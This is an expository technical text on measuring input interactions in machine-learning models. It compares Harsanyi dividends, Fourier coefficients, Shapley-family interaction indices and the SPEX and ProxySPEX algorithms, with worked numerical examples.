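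The reverse happens with XOR, the rule for the hall lamp. Its only non-constant Fourier term involves all the switches, but every nonempty group S has a dividend of (−2)^(|S|−1). With four switches, the dividends are 1 for each switch, −2 for each pair, 4 for each group of three and −8 for all four. When every switch is up, they add up to 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0, so the lamp is off. With ten switches, the largest dividend in magnitude would be −512, although the output would still always be 0 or 1.

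OR has a dividend of 1 for every group with an odd number of members and −1 for every group with a nonzero even number. A network that merely responds whenever at least one of ten synonyms is present would therefore have 1,023 dividends of equal magnitude, including one for all ten words together.

Many rules are simple to state but have no single-term description in any of these bases. For example, a rule that requires at least two of three features can be written in dividends as ab + ac + bc − 2abc, which has no effects of order one. In the Fourier basis, degree one accounts for 75% of the rule's variance, degree two for none, and degree three for 25%. Katar gives a larger example, a vote that passes if at least seven of twelve people support it. It has 1,586 nonzero dividends, and the largest in magnitude is −462 by Katar's formula.

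A statement such as "the model uses third-order interactions" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified basis. Researchers using different bases can correctly find either no pairwise effects or three in the two-of-three rule.

The highest order with a nonzero term is the same in all three bases. So is the R² with which effects up to a given order reproduce the outputs, as long as one refits the effects for each cutoff. The highest order is of little use for trained networks, because their small coefficients are rarely exactly zero, so it usually equals the number of inputs. The refitted R² is more useful, although it can miss what happens on the full input, as the ten-word example showed.

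### Fitting AND and OR terms together

A review can contain both phrases that need every word and words that can replace one another, so some researchers use AND and OR terms together. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) apply both to image, language and 3D-object models. Ten inputs give 2,048 possible terms but only 1,024 masked outputs, so infinitely many combinations of terms match the outputs exactly, and the researchers need a rule for choosing one.

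The method, which Li and Zhang set out in their note on AND and OR interactions, starts by splitting every output into two parts:

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + p(S)

v_or(S) = ½v(S) − p(S)

The p(S) are 2ⁿ adjustable numbers. Whatever their values, the dividends of v_and and the OR interactions of v_or together reproduce v. An optimiser then searches for the p(S) that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all these terms. This tends to push many terms to zero, giving what researchers call a sparse description. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same split and objective.

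The method can also leave a small error in each output if that makes the description shorter. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5% of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 2% of the average difference across inputs.

For v = a + 2ab + 3abc with no error allowed, the method keeps the dividends. Their absolute values add up to 6, and no combination can have a smaller total because the terms must add up to the full output of 6. For XOR with two inputs, the method finds a shorter description than either kind of term gives alone. The dividends are 1, 1 and −2, and the OR interactions are −1, −1 and 2, so the absolute values in each set add up to 4. Combining the two kinds gives an OR effect of +1 and an AND effect of −1, which reduces the total to 2. This description is also easy to read, because the output rises by 1 if at least one input is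 present, then falls back by 1 if both are.

With three inputs, however, XOR has more than one best answer. Writing OR(a, b, c) for a term that is 1 when at least one input is present, two of them are:

OR(a, b, c) − ab − ac − bc + 3abc

2·OR(a, b, c) − a − b − c + 2abc

Both are exact, with five terms and the smallest possible total size, 7. But one contains three pairwise effects and no single-input effects, while the other contains three single-input effects and no pairwise ones. They tie on the objective, so the orders a researcher reports would depend on details of the optimiser, such as its starting point. Real networks may rarely produce an exact tie, but in a near tie a small change in the outputs could change the reported orders.

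Optimising for sparsity also rests on the assumption that a good description consists of a few AND and OR effects. If researchers added parity terms to the list, one term and a constant would again be enough to describe XOR. The objective does not favour low orders, because a ten-input effect of size 1 adds as much to it as a single-input effect of the same size.

A short description produced by this method is therefore partly a result of the search. It is still informative, because most functions have no short description for any search to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective encourages sparsity, and they treat the actual number of large terms as something to test. They also acknowledge that networks may encode other types of pattern and that AND and OR terms are only one possible representation.

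### Why noise grows in the Harsanyi basis

Errors in the outputs also affect the coefficients differently in each basis. Suppose v = a + 2ab + 3abc, but the measured output for the fully masked input is 0.1 instead of 0. Every dividend includes that output at full size, so all eight dividends are wrong by 0.1. Each Fourier coefficient averages the eight outputs, so it is wrong by 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

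The problem gets worse with more inputs, because a dividend of k inputs adds and subtracts 2^k outputs without averaging them. If the outputs have independent errors of typical size σ, the dividend has a typical error of 2^(k/2) × σ. For ten inputs, that is 32 times the typical error in a single output.

Katar uses a condition number, the largest factor by which a calculation can magnify a relative error, to measure the worst case for all the dividends together. Each additional input multiplies this number by about 2.6, the square of the golden ratio, so it reaches 4.9 million with 16 inputs. For the Fourier basis it is always 1, because orthogonal patterns of equal size preserve the total squared error.

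A network usually gives the same output for the same masked input, so random measurement error is often small. Much of the "noise" consists of small effects that a short description leaves out. In the Fourier basis, the average squared error from leaving out terms is exactly the sum of the squares of their coefficients. For example, omitting 1,000 coefficients of size 0.01 causes a typical error of about 0.3, although the error for a particular input can be much larger. This rule does not hold for dividends, because their AND terms overlap and their errors can reinforce one another.

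This affected the choice of basis for finding interactions in long texts. The algorithm in *Learning to Understand* searched for large dividends, and one version could in theory tolerate some noise. Kang and colleagues later reported that it failed in practice because the Harsanyi basis amplified the noise, and they used Fourier coefficients for SPEX instead.

The Fourier basis doesn't make a single high-order AND effect any easier to detect, though. Suppose a ten-way AND effect has a size of 3 and each output has an independent error of 0.1. The ten-way dividend is then 3, with a typical error of 3.2, and the matching Fourier coefficient is about 0.0029, with a typical error of about 0.0031.

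## Shapley interaction indices and what each one averages

Because every extra input doubles the number of dividends, researchers usually compress them into scores for single inputs or small groups. The best-known score for single inputs is the Shapley value, which splits each dividend equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ D(T)/t, over every T that contains i

Here t is the number of members of T. For Ann, Ben and Cal, whose earnings are v = a + 2ab + 3abc, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. We get the same values by adding the people one at a time in random order, crediting each with the change in earnings when they arrive, and averaging over all orders. The two methods agree because a coalition's dividend is added to the earnings when its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last.

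Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, list four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. Linearity means that an input's score for the sum of two functions is the sum of its scores for each function. Symmetry means that if the inputs are relabelled, each keeps its score under its new label. The dummy axiom means that an input that always adds the same amount gets that amount as its score. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the full and fully masked outputs, which is 6 in the example.

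The additive function 3a + 2b + c, which has no interactions, also has Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1. It describes what Ann, Ben and Cal earn very poorly. It predicts 4 for Ann and Cal together, who earn 1, and its R² is below 3%, although the best additive function reaches 70%. Butler and colleagues mention a similar problem with SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Its R² on language models can be below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

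### Averaging a joint effect over contexts

Grabisch and Roubens wanted a score that would show why a player's value is high. Two players might earn little separately and a lot together, and their individual values wouldn't reveal this. Their starting point is the joint effect of a group S when a set R of other inputs is present:

Δ(S, R) = Σ (−1)^(s−|L|) v(R ∪ L), over every L inside S

Here s is the number of members of S. For a pair, this is the four-value calculation. The joint effect of Ann and Ben is 2 without Cal and 5 with Cal, so a single score for the pair has to average these two values in some way.

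The Shapley interaction index uses these weights, where n is the number of inputs and r the number in R:

SII(S) = Σ [r!(n−s−r)!/(n−s+1)!] Δ(S, R), over every R outside S

In other words, it averages the joint effect over all contexts of the same size, then gives each context size equal weight. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context equal weight instead:

BII(S) = (1/2^(n−s)) Σ Δ(S, R), over every R outside S

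This is the average that Katar obtained by multiplying a Fourier coefficient by (−2)^s. Both indices are simpler in terms of dividends:

SII(S) = Σ D(T)/(t−s+1), over every T that contains S

BII(S) = Σ D(T)/2^(t−s), over every T that contains S

With three inputs, each pair has only two possible contexts, so the indices agree on pairs. Ann and Ben score 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, and the other two pairs score 3/2 = 1.5 each. For single inputs, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value, while the Banzhaf scores are 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75.

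Both indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, under which a dummy input has no interactions. They also satisfy a recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal one member's score when the other is always present, minus that member's score when the other is always absent. Ann's Shapley value is 4.5 if Ben is always present and 1 if he is always absent, so their Shapley interaction score is 3.5.

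Neither index satisfies efficiency once it includes pairs. The three Shapley values already add up to 6, and the pair scores add another 6.5. The Banzhaf scores don't add up to 6 even for single inputs. They do satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two inputs merge into one, the merged input's score is the sum of theirs. If Ann and Ben always work as a unit, the unit's Banzhaf score is 4.5, which is 2.75 + 1.75. Its Shapley value is also 4.5, but their separate Shapley values add up to 5. This could matter for text, where one model may use a single token for a string that another splits in two.

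### Indices that sum to the output

Later indices restore efficiency by choosing a maximum order k in advance and dividing the whole output among groups of up to k inputs.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give every group smaller than k its own dividend and nothing else. Groups of exactly k inputs share the rest. In the formula, C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m:

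ST(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S, R)/C(n−1, r), over every R outside S

The Shapley-Taylor index splits the dividend of each group T with more than k members equally among the k-member groups inside it, so each gets D(T)/C(t, k), where t is the size of T. At order two, Ann, Ben and Cal score 1, 0 and 0, the pair of Ann and Ben scores 2 + 3/3 = 3, and the other pairs score 1 each, for a total of 6. The index replaces the recursive axiom with an "interaction distribution" axiom, which requires that a pure AND effect add nothing to the scores of smaller groups inside it, unless those groups have k members.

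The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of k inputs and correct the smaller groups to make the total right. (The "n" in the name is the maximum order, here written k.) For groups smaller than k, the rule is:

Φₖ(S) = Φₖ₋₁(S) + B(k−s) Σ SII(T), over every T of size k that contains S

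The numbers B are the Bernoulli numbers, with B(1) = −1/2 and B(2) = 1/6. At order two, the correction therefore subtracts half of every pair score from each input in the pair. Ann's score becomes 3 − (3.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5, and Ben's and Cal's become −0.5 each. The resulting values satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, but the correction breaks the recursive axiom.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a curve-fitting problem. They choose scores for all groups of up to k inputs so that adding up the scores inside each masked version comes as close as possible to its output. The fit must be exact for the full and fully masked inputs. A version that keeps r inputs has its squared error weighted in proportion to (n−1)/[C(n, r) × r(n−r)]. The solution is:

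FS(S) = D(S) + (−1)^(k−s) × [s/(k+s)] × C(k, s) × Σ [C(t−1, k)/C(t+k−1, k+s)] D(T), over every T larger than k that contains S

Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index based on such a fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. It does not satisfy the recursive or interaction distribution axioms. In the example, it adds half of the three-way dividend to each pair and subtracts a sixth of it from each single input, which gives the same scores as the n-Shapley values. The two methods differ for larger groups. For a four-way group, Faith-Shap adds 3/10 of the dividend to each pair, while the n-Shapley values add 1/3.

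A related index, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all masked versions equally and doesn't require an exact fit for any of them. Its order-two scores are therefore those of the refitted description with an R² of 96.5%. The index satisfies 2-efficiency but not efficiency.

The table shows all the order-two scores and what happened to the three-way dividend of 3.

| Index | a, b, c | ab, ac, bc | Total | Where the three-way dividend went |
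| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividends only | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 3 | omitted |
| Shapley interaction | 3, 2, 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 12.5 | 1 to each input, 1.5 to each pair |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.75, 1.75, 0.75 | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 11.75 | 0.75 to each input, 1.5 to each pair |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 to each pair |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 to each pair, −0.5 to each input |
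| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.25, −0.75, −0.75 | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 5.25 | 1.5 to each pair, −0.75 to each input, 0.375 to a constant |

We can compare what the pair scores average by supposing that each of the other inputs is present with probability x. Tsai and colleagues use this idea to compare indices, and *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses it to compute Shapley values. In our example, the expected joint effect of Ann and Ben is 2 + 3x, because Cal raises it from 2 to 5. The dividend is this effect at x = 0, and the Banzhaf index is the effect at x = 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages the effect over all x from 0 to 1 equally. At order two, Shapley-Taylor weights each x by 2(1−x), which favours contexts where few of the other inputs are present, and Faith-Shap weights it by 6x(1−x), which favours contexts where about half of them are.

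### What a pairwise score can hide

Ann and Cal have no joint effect unless Ben is present, so their dividend is 0, but every index in the table gives the pair a score of at least 1. A large pairwise score is therefore not evidence that a model combines inputs in pairs, because an index that stops at order two either leaves out the effects of larger groups or adds them to other scores.

This can be misleading, as the ten-item checklist shows. Its only effect is a ten-way AND of size 1, but at order two, Shapley-Taylor gives each of the 45 pairs a score of 1/45 and each single item a score of 0. Someone who saw only those scores would conclude that the rule was entirely pairwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/9, so the pairs add up to 5, five times the actual effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this inflation grows in proportion to the number of inputs in the AND.

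Averaging can also cancel out strong effects. The hall lamp with four switches has a Banzhaf score of 0 for every single switch, pair and group of three. In the rule that requires at least two of three features, any two features are synergistic when the third is absent (+1) and redundant when it is present (−1), so their Shapley interaction score averages to 0.

Raising the maximum order to see whether the lower-order scores change is a useful check. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a function has no effects above order k, then the n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores at order k recover its components exactly. In the example, going from order two to order three changes the n-Shapley pair scores from 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5 to 2, 0 and 0. These new scores equal the dividends, as n-Shapley scores always do at the highest order. Bordt and von Luxburg also plotted the score for age in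 a model that classified people by income. At order one, people of the same age got different scores, because each score included part of age's interactions with other features. At order ten, which covered all the features, the score depended only on age.

But the check can fail. For the two-of-three rule, the n-Shapley values are the same at orders one and two, with 1/3 for each feature and 0 for each pair. They change only at order three, to 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three.

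### Which axioms to keep

Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency don't determine a single interaction index, as the same rule shows. At order two, Faith-Shap gives each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, while Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. Both indices satisfy all four axioms, but the rule appears purely additive under Faith-Shap and purely pairwise under Shapley-Taylor.

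Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the Shapley interaction index because its scores don't sum to the output, and because correcting them so that they do can give single inputs the wrong sign. In the example, Ben and Cal never lower the earnings, yet their corrected scores are −0.5. Faith-Shap gives them the same scores, so the second objection applies to it as well.

Tsai and colleagues reply with an example in which Shapley-Taylor gives a pair's score the wrong sign. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1, so the expected pair score is about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone produces no payoff, and then divides the full payoff of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, or +0.1 each. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

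Tsai and colleagues also call the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than the other four. But the best weighted fit is an extra requirement too, and it is natural mainly for someone who wants to predict masked outputs. Grabisch and Roubens were measuring whether players gain from cooperating, so it isn't obvious that their scores should sum to any particular total.

Which index to use depends on the question. The Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index is enough to show whether two inputs usually reinforce or duplicate each other. Shapley-Taylor is suited to dividing up the output without mixing the effects of larger groups into the scores of groups below the maximum order. Faith-Shap is better for predicting masked outputs with a short formula, and Faith-Banzhaf is better still if errors on all masked versions of the input matter equally. None of these indices can show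 how many inputs act jointly if it is cut off at order two.

### Where interactions changed the conclusion

Even pairwise scores can prevent a mistake that single-input scores would cause. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT model that rated film reviews. In a review that mentioned the "only good" element of a poor film, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction score was −0.375.

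Butler and colleagues found that interactions also changed which parts of a language model seemed important. They treated attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as inputs and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history as the output. They chose which heads to remove using either LASSO, which here estimated only single-head effects, or a set of Fourier terms that included interactions. These terms are Banzhaf interaction scores on a different scale. The model kept more of its accuracy when they used interactions, whether the heads came from early, middle or late layers. Some of the improvement may have come from the fitting method, since they estimated the interactions with decision trees.

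Much of what people want to explain in models that match images to captions is how words and parts of the image interact. Single-input scores can show that the word "dog" and an image patch each raise the match score, but not that they do so together. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) therefore used Faith-Banzhaf at order two to explain how CLIP, one such model, scored 200 image-caption pairs. The resulting interaction scores can link a word to a patch, but a high score for "dog" and one patch could still be part of a larger effect that also depends on the patches showing the rest of the dog.

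## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

Raising the maximum order can show whether a pairwise score hides a larger effect, but the computation required grows quickly. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, which is about a million for 20 words and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Estimating an index such as Faith-Shap requires only a sample of these, but it still requires listing every group of up to d inputs, and the number of groups grows roughly as n^d. A text of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion groups of five. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 inputs.

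The SPEX algorithm finds interactions without listing every group of inputs. It works with Fourier coefficients, the weights of odd-or-even patterns, and assumes that only a few are large and that those involve few inputs. Finding the large coefficients then resembles recovering a short message from a noisy signal, a problem engineers solved decades ago with error-correcting codes.

### How SPEX chooses its masks

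SPEX starts with eight random lists of words from the text. For each combination of lists, it masks the words that appear on an odd number of the lists in that combination. This gives 2⁸ = 256 masked versions of the text.

Applying the Fourier formula to the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, or bins, each the sum of many coefficients. A group's bin depends on whether the group shares an odd or even number of words with each of the eight lists. If only 100 coefficients are large, about two-thirds of them will be the only large one in their bin.

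SPEX then works out which group each of these belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs with a fixed set of words switched in every version, so that masked words in the set become visible and visible ones become masked. This reverses the sign of a group's coefficient if the set contains an odd number of the group's members, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Switching only the word "lever" would therefore show whether "lever" belongs to the group. Testing every word this way would take 100 repeats for a text of 100 words. SPEX needs only 40, because it takes the sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. It does all this three times with different random lists, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 masked versions. The total grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words.

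A standard decoding algorithm identifies the group from the pattern of sign changes. Some signs will be wrong because smaller coefficients in the same bin interfere. Kang and colleagues use a code that can correct five errors, but the decoder starts with an empty group, so every actual member also counts as an error. It can identify a group of three despite two wrong signs, but a group of five only if all the signs are right. SPEX can retry with the least certain signs reversed, which helps with interference but doesn't raise the limit of five members.

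After identifying a coefficient, SPEX estimates its size and subtracts it from its bin in each of the three sets. A bin that had two large coefficients may now have only one, which SPEX can then decode. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it finds no new coefficients.

### What SPEX found

One test ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and treated each sentence as an input. In an example with 128 sentences, the most important third-order interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. With 341,376 possible groups of three, this match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

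Kang and colleagues also scored the ten most important interactions for each question by the average share of their members that people had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. This is weaker evidence, because the effect of a single marked sentence gets the maximum score, so a method could score well without finding any correct group. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise a related objection, although Yu helped develop SPEX. They point out that people marked sentences without indicating how they combine, so an overlap doesn't show that people would interpret the interactions the same way.

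SPEX also found the four-word interaction behind GPT-4o mini's error on the modified trolley problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly on that problem, with 11.8% of its answers correct, but apparently for different reasons. Its interactions included a third-order one between "you", "haven't" and "yet", which come from a closing remark that pulling the lever might strain someone who hasn't stretched. The correct answer is to leave the lever alone, and the remark gives another reason to do so, yet deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%. This confirms that the remark misled the model, but not that those three words did so jointly.

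### ProxySPEX and decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs per input is a lot for a large model. Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which matches SPEX's R² with about a tenth as many runs. It masks words at random, runs the model, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Each tree checks whether particular words are present and gives a number based on the result. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' numbers.

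ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees. In the example with "never" and "fails", the model's score was 3 with both words, −2 with only "fails", −1 with only "never" and 1 with neither. A tree could check for "never" first and "fails" second. In the branch without "never", the coefficient for "fails" is half the difference between the scores without and with "fails", (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. In the branch with "never", it is (−1 − 3)/2 = −2. The coefficient for the pair is half the difference between these two coefficients, (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75. Multiplying it by 4 gives 7, which matches the joint effect calculated directly from the four scores.

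Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on image-caption pairs from the MS-COCO dataset, with 60 to 85 words and image patches each. In both tasks, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the complete trees did. They also used HotpotQA and DROP, whose questions about paragraphs require operations such as counting and sorting. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO with only single-input effects. Masking the inputs that ProxySPEX rated most influential changed the output over 20% more than masking those that LASSO rated most influential. The masking test matters because it starts from the full input, whereas R² is calculated on inputs with about half their parts masked.

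The method can also treat training examples as inputs. Butler and colleagues applied it to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, using results from 300,000 networks, each trained by other researchers on a random half of the images. It found synergies between images of different classes and redundancies between near-duplicates. One apparent synergy was between bird images that were actually redundant. Butler and colleagues attribute this error to strong higher-order interactions involving the same images, which an analysis limited to pairs misses.

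### Are large interactions built from smaller ones?

ProxySPEX relies on what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, in which the subsets of an important interaction tend to be important too. To measure it, they ran SPEX on 20 samples until its R² exceeded 0.9 and listed the largest coefficients. For each group on the list, they calculated what percentage of the subsets formed by removing one member were also listed. The average was above 80% in both the film-review and image-caption tasks.

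This average can be high even if few of the larger groups' subsets are on the list. A single input has only one such subset, the empty set, which will nearly always be on the list because its coefficient is the average output. In Butler and colleagues' illustration, the list contains the empty set, input 1, input 2, and the pair of inputs 1 and 3. Only one of the pair's two single-input subsets is on the list, but the overall rate is 7/8. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list, gave lower rates as the list grew, though Butler and colleagues still consider them strong support for hierarchy.

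Whether effects look hierarchical also depends on the choice of basis. A pure AND effect like the face detector's has Fourier coefficients of equal size for every nonempty group of its inputs, so it would pass every test of hierarchy among those coefficients. Passing such a test therefore doesn't rule out a pure three-way effect.

Trees have trouble when there is no hierarchy. A tree splits the data on one input at a time, choosing each split by how much it improves the prediction. With a pattern like the hall lamp's, no split helps until the tree has split on all the other switches. Butler and colleagues found that trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten odd-or-even patterns of five inputs each and no smaller effects.

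### Other ways to approximate the model

Tensor networks can also stand in for the model. They replace the table of 2ⁿ outputs with small linked tables. The size of the links, called the rank, limits how complex the dependence between different parts of the input can be. Once fitted, a tensor network can be used to compute interaction scores of any order without running the original model again.

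Higher-order interactions are much harder to recover, even with few inputs. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) tested the approach on a small neural network trained on diabetes data, with few enough inputs to calculate the exact scores. The cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.994 for single inputs, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for groups of three. An established method, KernelSHAP-IQ, did little better on groups of three, at 0.175 with 1,000 model runs. One reason is that the largest possible error in a score doubles with each order.

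A later version by Heidari and Rabusseau arranges the tables to match the bonds in a molecule. On small molecules, its scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 for single atoms and about 0.96 for pairs. For groups of three, the similarity was 0.48 when Heidari and Rabusseau chose masks uniformly at random, but 0.91 when they added masks that differed only in a few neighbouring atoms. They warn that higher-order scores can be poor even when R² is high.

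Thies and colleagues use trees again in ProxySHAP, which can also estimate and correct the trees' errors. It had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets, and it works with more than 1,000 inputs. But with n inputs, the variance of the correction can grow as n^(k−1) for interactions of order k. For 100 inputs, that is a factor of 100 for pairs and a million for groups of four. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. Without it, any group whose members never appear together on one path through a tree gets a score of zero, even if the model combines them.

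### How much is left for higher orders

Kang and colleagues set SPEX's limit at five because, they write, the degree is less than five "most of the time". Their results can't confirm this, since SPEX would not have identified larger groups. They report how many coefficients SPEX found, but not how many were of each degree. Later work has kept the same limit. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, reports running SPEX with a maximum order of five and finding most of the variance at the lower orders. Tests on artificial data can have a similar bias. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on functions made from a few low-order patterns.

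Faith-Banzhaf, which Kang and colleagues ran for comparison, provides better evidence. It includes every group up to a chosen order, so it doesn't assume that large effects are few or nested. The table shows the average R² on masked versions not used for fitting. The film-review model was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the other tasks used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A dash means the calculation required too much computation.

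| Task and input length | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | – | – | 0.48 |
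| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

For short film reviews, effects of up to four words account for practically all the variation, and single words and pairs alone account for 96%. This is good evidence that DistilBERT's response to random masking is low-order on these reviews.

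In HotpotQA, by contrast, where inputs have 8 to 15 sentences, single sentences account for 38% of the variation, pairs for another 25%, groups of three for 14% and groups of four for 7%. Most of the remaining 16% seems to come from groups of five or more, even though every question can be answered from three sentences or fewer. Poor estimates probably explain little of it, because the fit estimated at most 1,941 effects from more than 16,000 masked versions. The output measured here was the log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which shows how unlikely the answer becomes after masking, and a different measure might give a different share.

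The unexplained share is larger for longer inputs. SPEX leaves 29% of the variation unexplained in the longest reviews and 52% in DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. SPEX also misses smaller effects, so these figures don't measure the higher-order share. With 16 to 31 HotpotQA sentences, it did worse than Faith-Banzhaf at order three, so it must have missed at least 5% of the variation at orders one to three. In the longest reviews, it kept an average of 82 coefficients for more than a thousand words, so much of what it missed could be small effects of single words.

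Random masking also makes large AND effects, such as the ten-word bonus that barely changed R², hard to detect with any algorithm. SPEX uses 31,488 masked versions of a 100-word text, and all ten words would be visible in only about 31 of them.

Raising SPEX's limit from five to ten would only about double the number of runs for a 100-word text, so testing for higher orders this way would take fairly little extra compute. The test could reveal a ten-input version of the hall lamp's pattern, but it would probably still miss the ten-item checklist, because each set of runs has only 256 bins for the checklist's 1,023 equally small coefficients.

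## How units, masking and output scale change the measured order

Before running any of these algorithms, an analyst has to decide what counts as one input, what replaces a masked input, and which number to read as the output. Each decision can change the order measured for the same network.

### Output scale

Suppose a score starts at 1 and each of five inputs doubles it. If xᵢ is 1 when input i is present and 0 when it is masked, then:

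v = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)(1 + x₄)(1 + x₅)

Multiplying this out gives one term for every group of inputs, and each term has a coefficient of 1. All 31 nonempty groups therefore have a dividend of 1, including the group of all five. The full score is 32, and single inputs account for only 5 of the rise of 31. But the logarithm of the same score is a plain sum:

log₂ v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

On this scale there are five first-order effects and no joint effects. The change of scale affects R² less than it affects the dividends. The best additive description of the raw score has an R² of 80%, and adding pairwise terms raises it to 98%. For the full input, however, the additive description gives a score of about 20 instead of 32.

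A classifier's output can be read as a probability p, as log p, or as the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the log odds start at −5 and each of five inputs adds 2, so all five together raise the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. The table gives the dividend of a single group of each size.

| Inputs in the group | Log odds | Probability | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
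| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |

The highest order is one, five or four, depending on the column. The five-way dividend for the probability is larger than the full range of a probability, which runs from 0 to 1.

Published studies measure model output on different scales. Li and Zhang use log odds. Kang and colleagues use a logit for film reviews but log-perplexity for generated answers. Log-perplexity is based on log-probabilities and flattens out as the model becomes confident. This flattening could explain some of the variation in HotpotQA that seemed to come from groups of five or more sentences.

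Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. In the film review, adding "never" raised the score when "fails" was present and lowered it when "fails" was absent. This reversal, like the one in the hall lamp example, remains after any such change, and no additive function can produce it.

The ten-item checklist has no such reversal. Suppose the log odds of takeoff start at −95 and each passed check adds 10. Nine passes give a probability of 0.7% and ten give 99.3%. The probability therefore behaves almost exactly like a ten-way AND, while the log odds are a sum. A person can easily add ten numbers and compare the total with a threshold. So for a comparison with human limits, a low order on one simple scale is enough, even if the order is high on others.

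The output scale has to be simple. If five inputs add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to a hidden score, each of the 32 masked versions gets a different total. A curve that can take any value at each total could then reproduce any function of the five inputs, including the lamp.

Using two scales in one formula causes a different problem. Some studies of yeast predict a mutant's fitness by multiplying the effects of its mutations, but measure the deviation from that prediction by subtraction. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025) calls this a "chimeric" formula. For pairs of mutations, it always gives the joint effect the same sign as a consistently multiplicative formula, but for three or more mutations the signs may differ.

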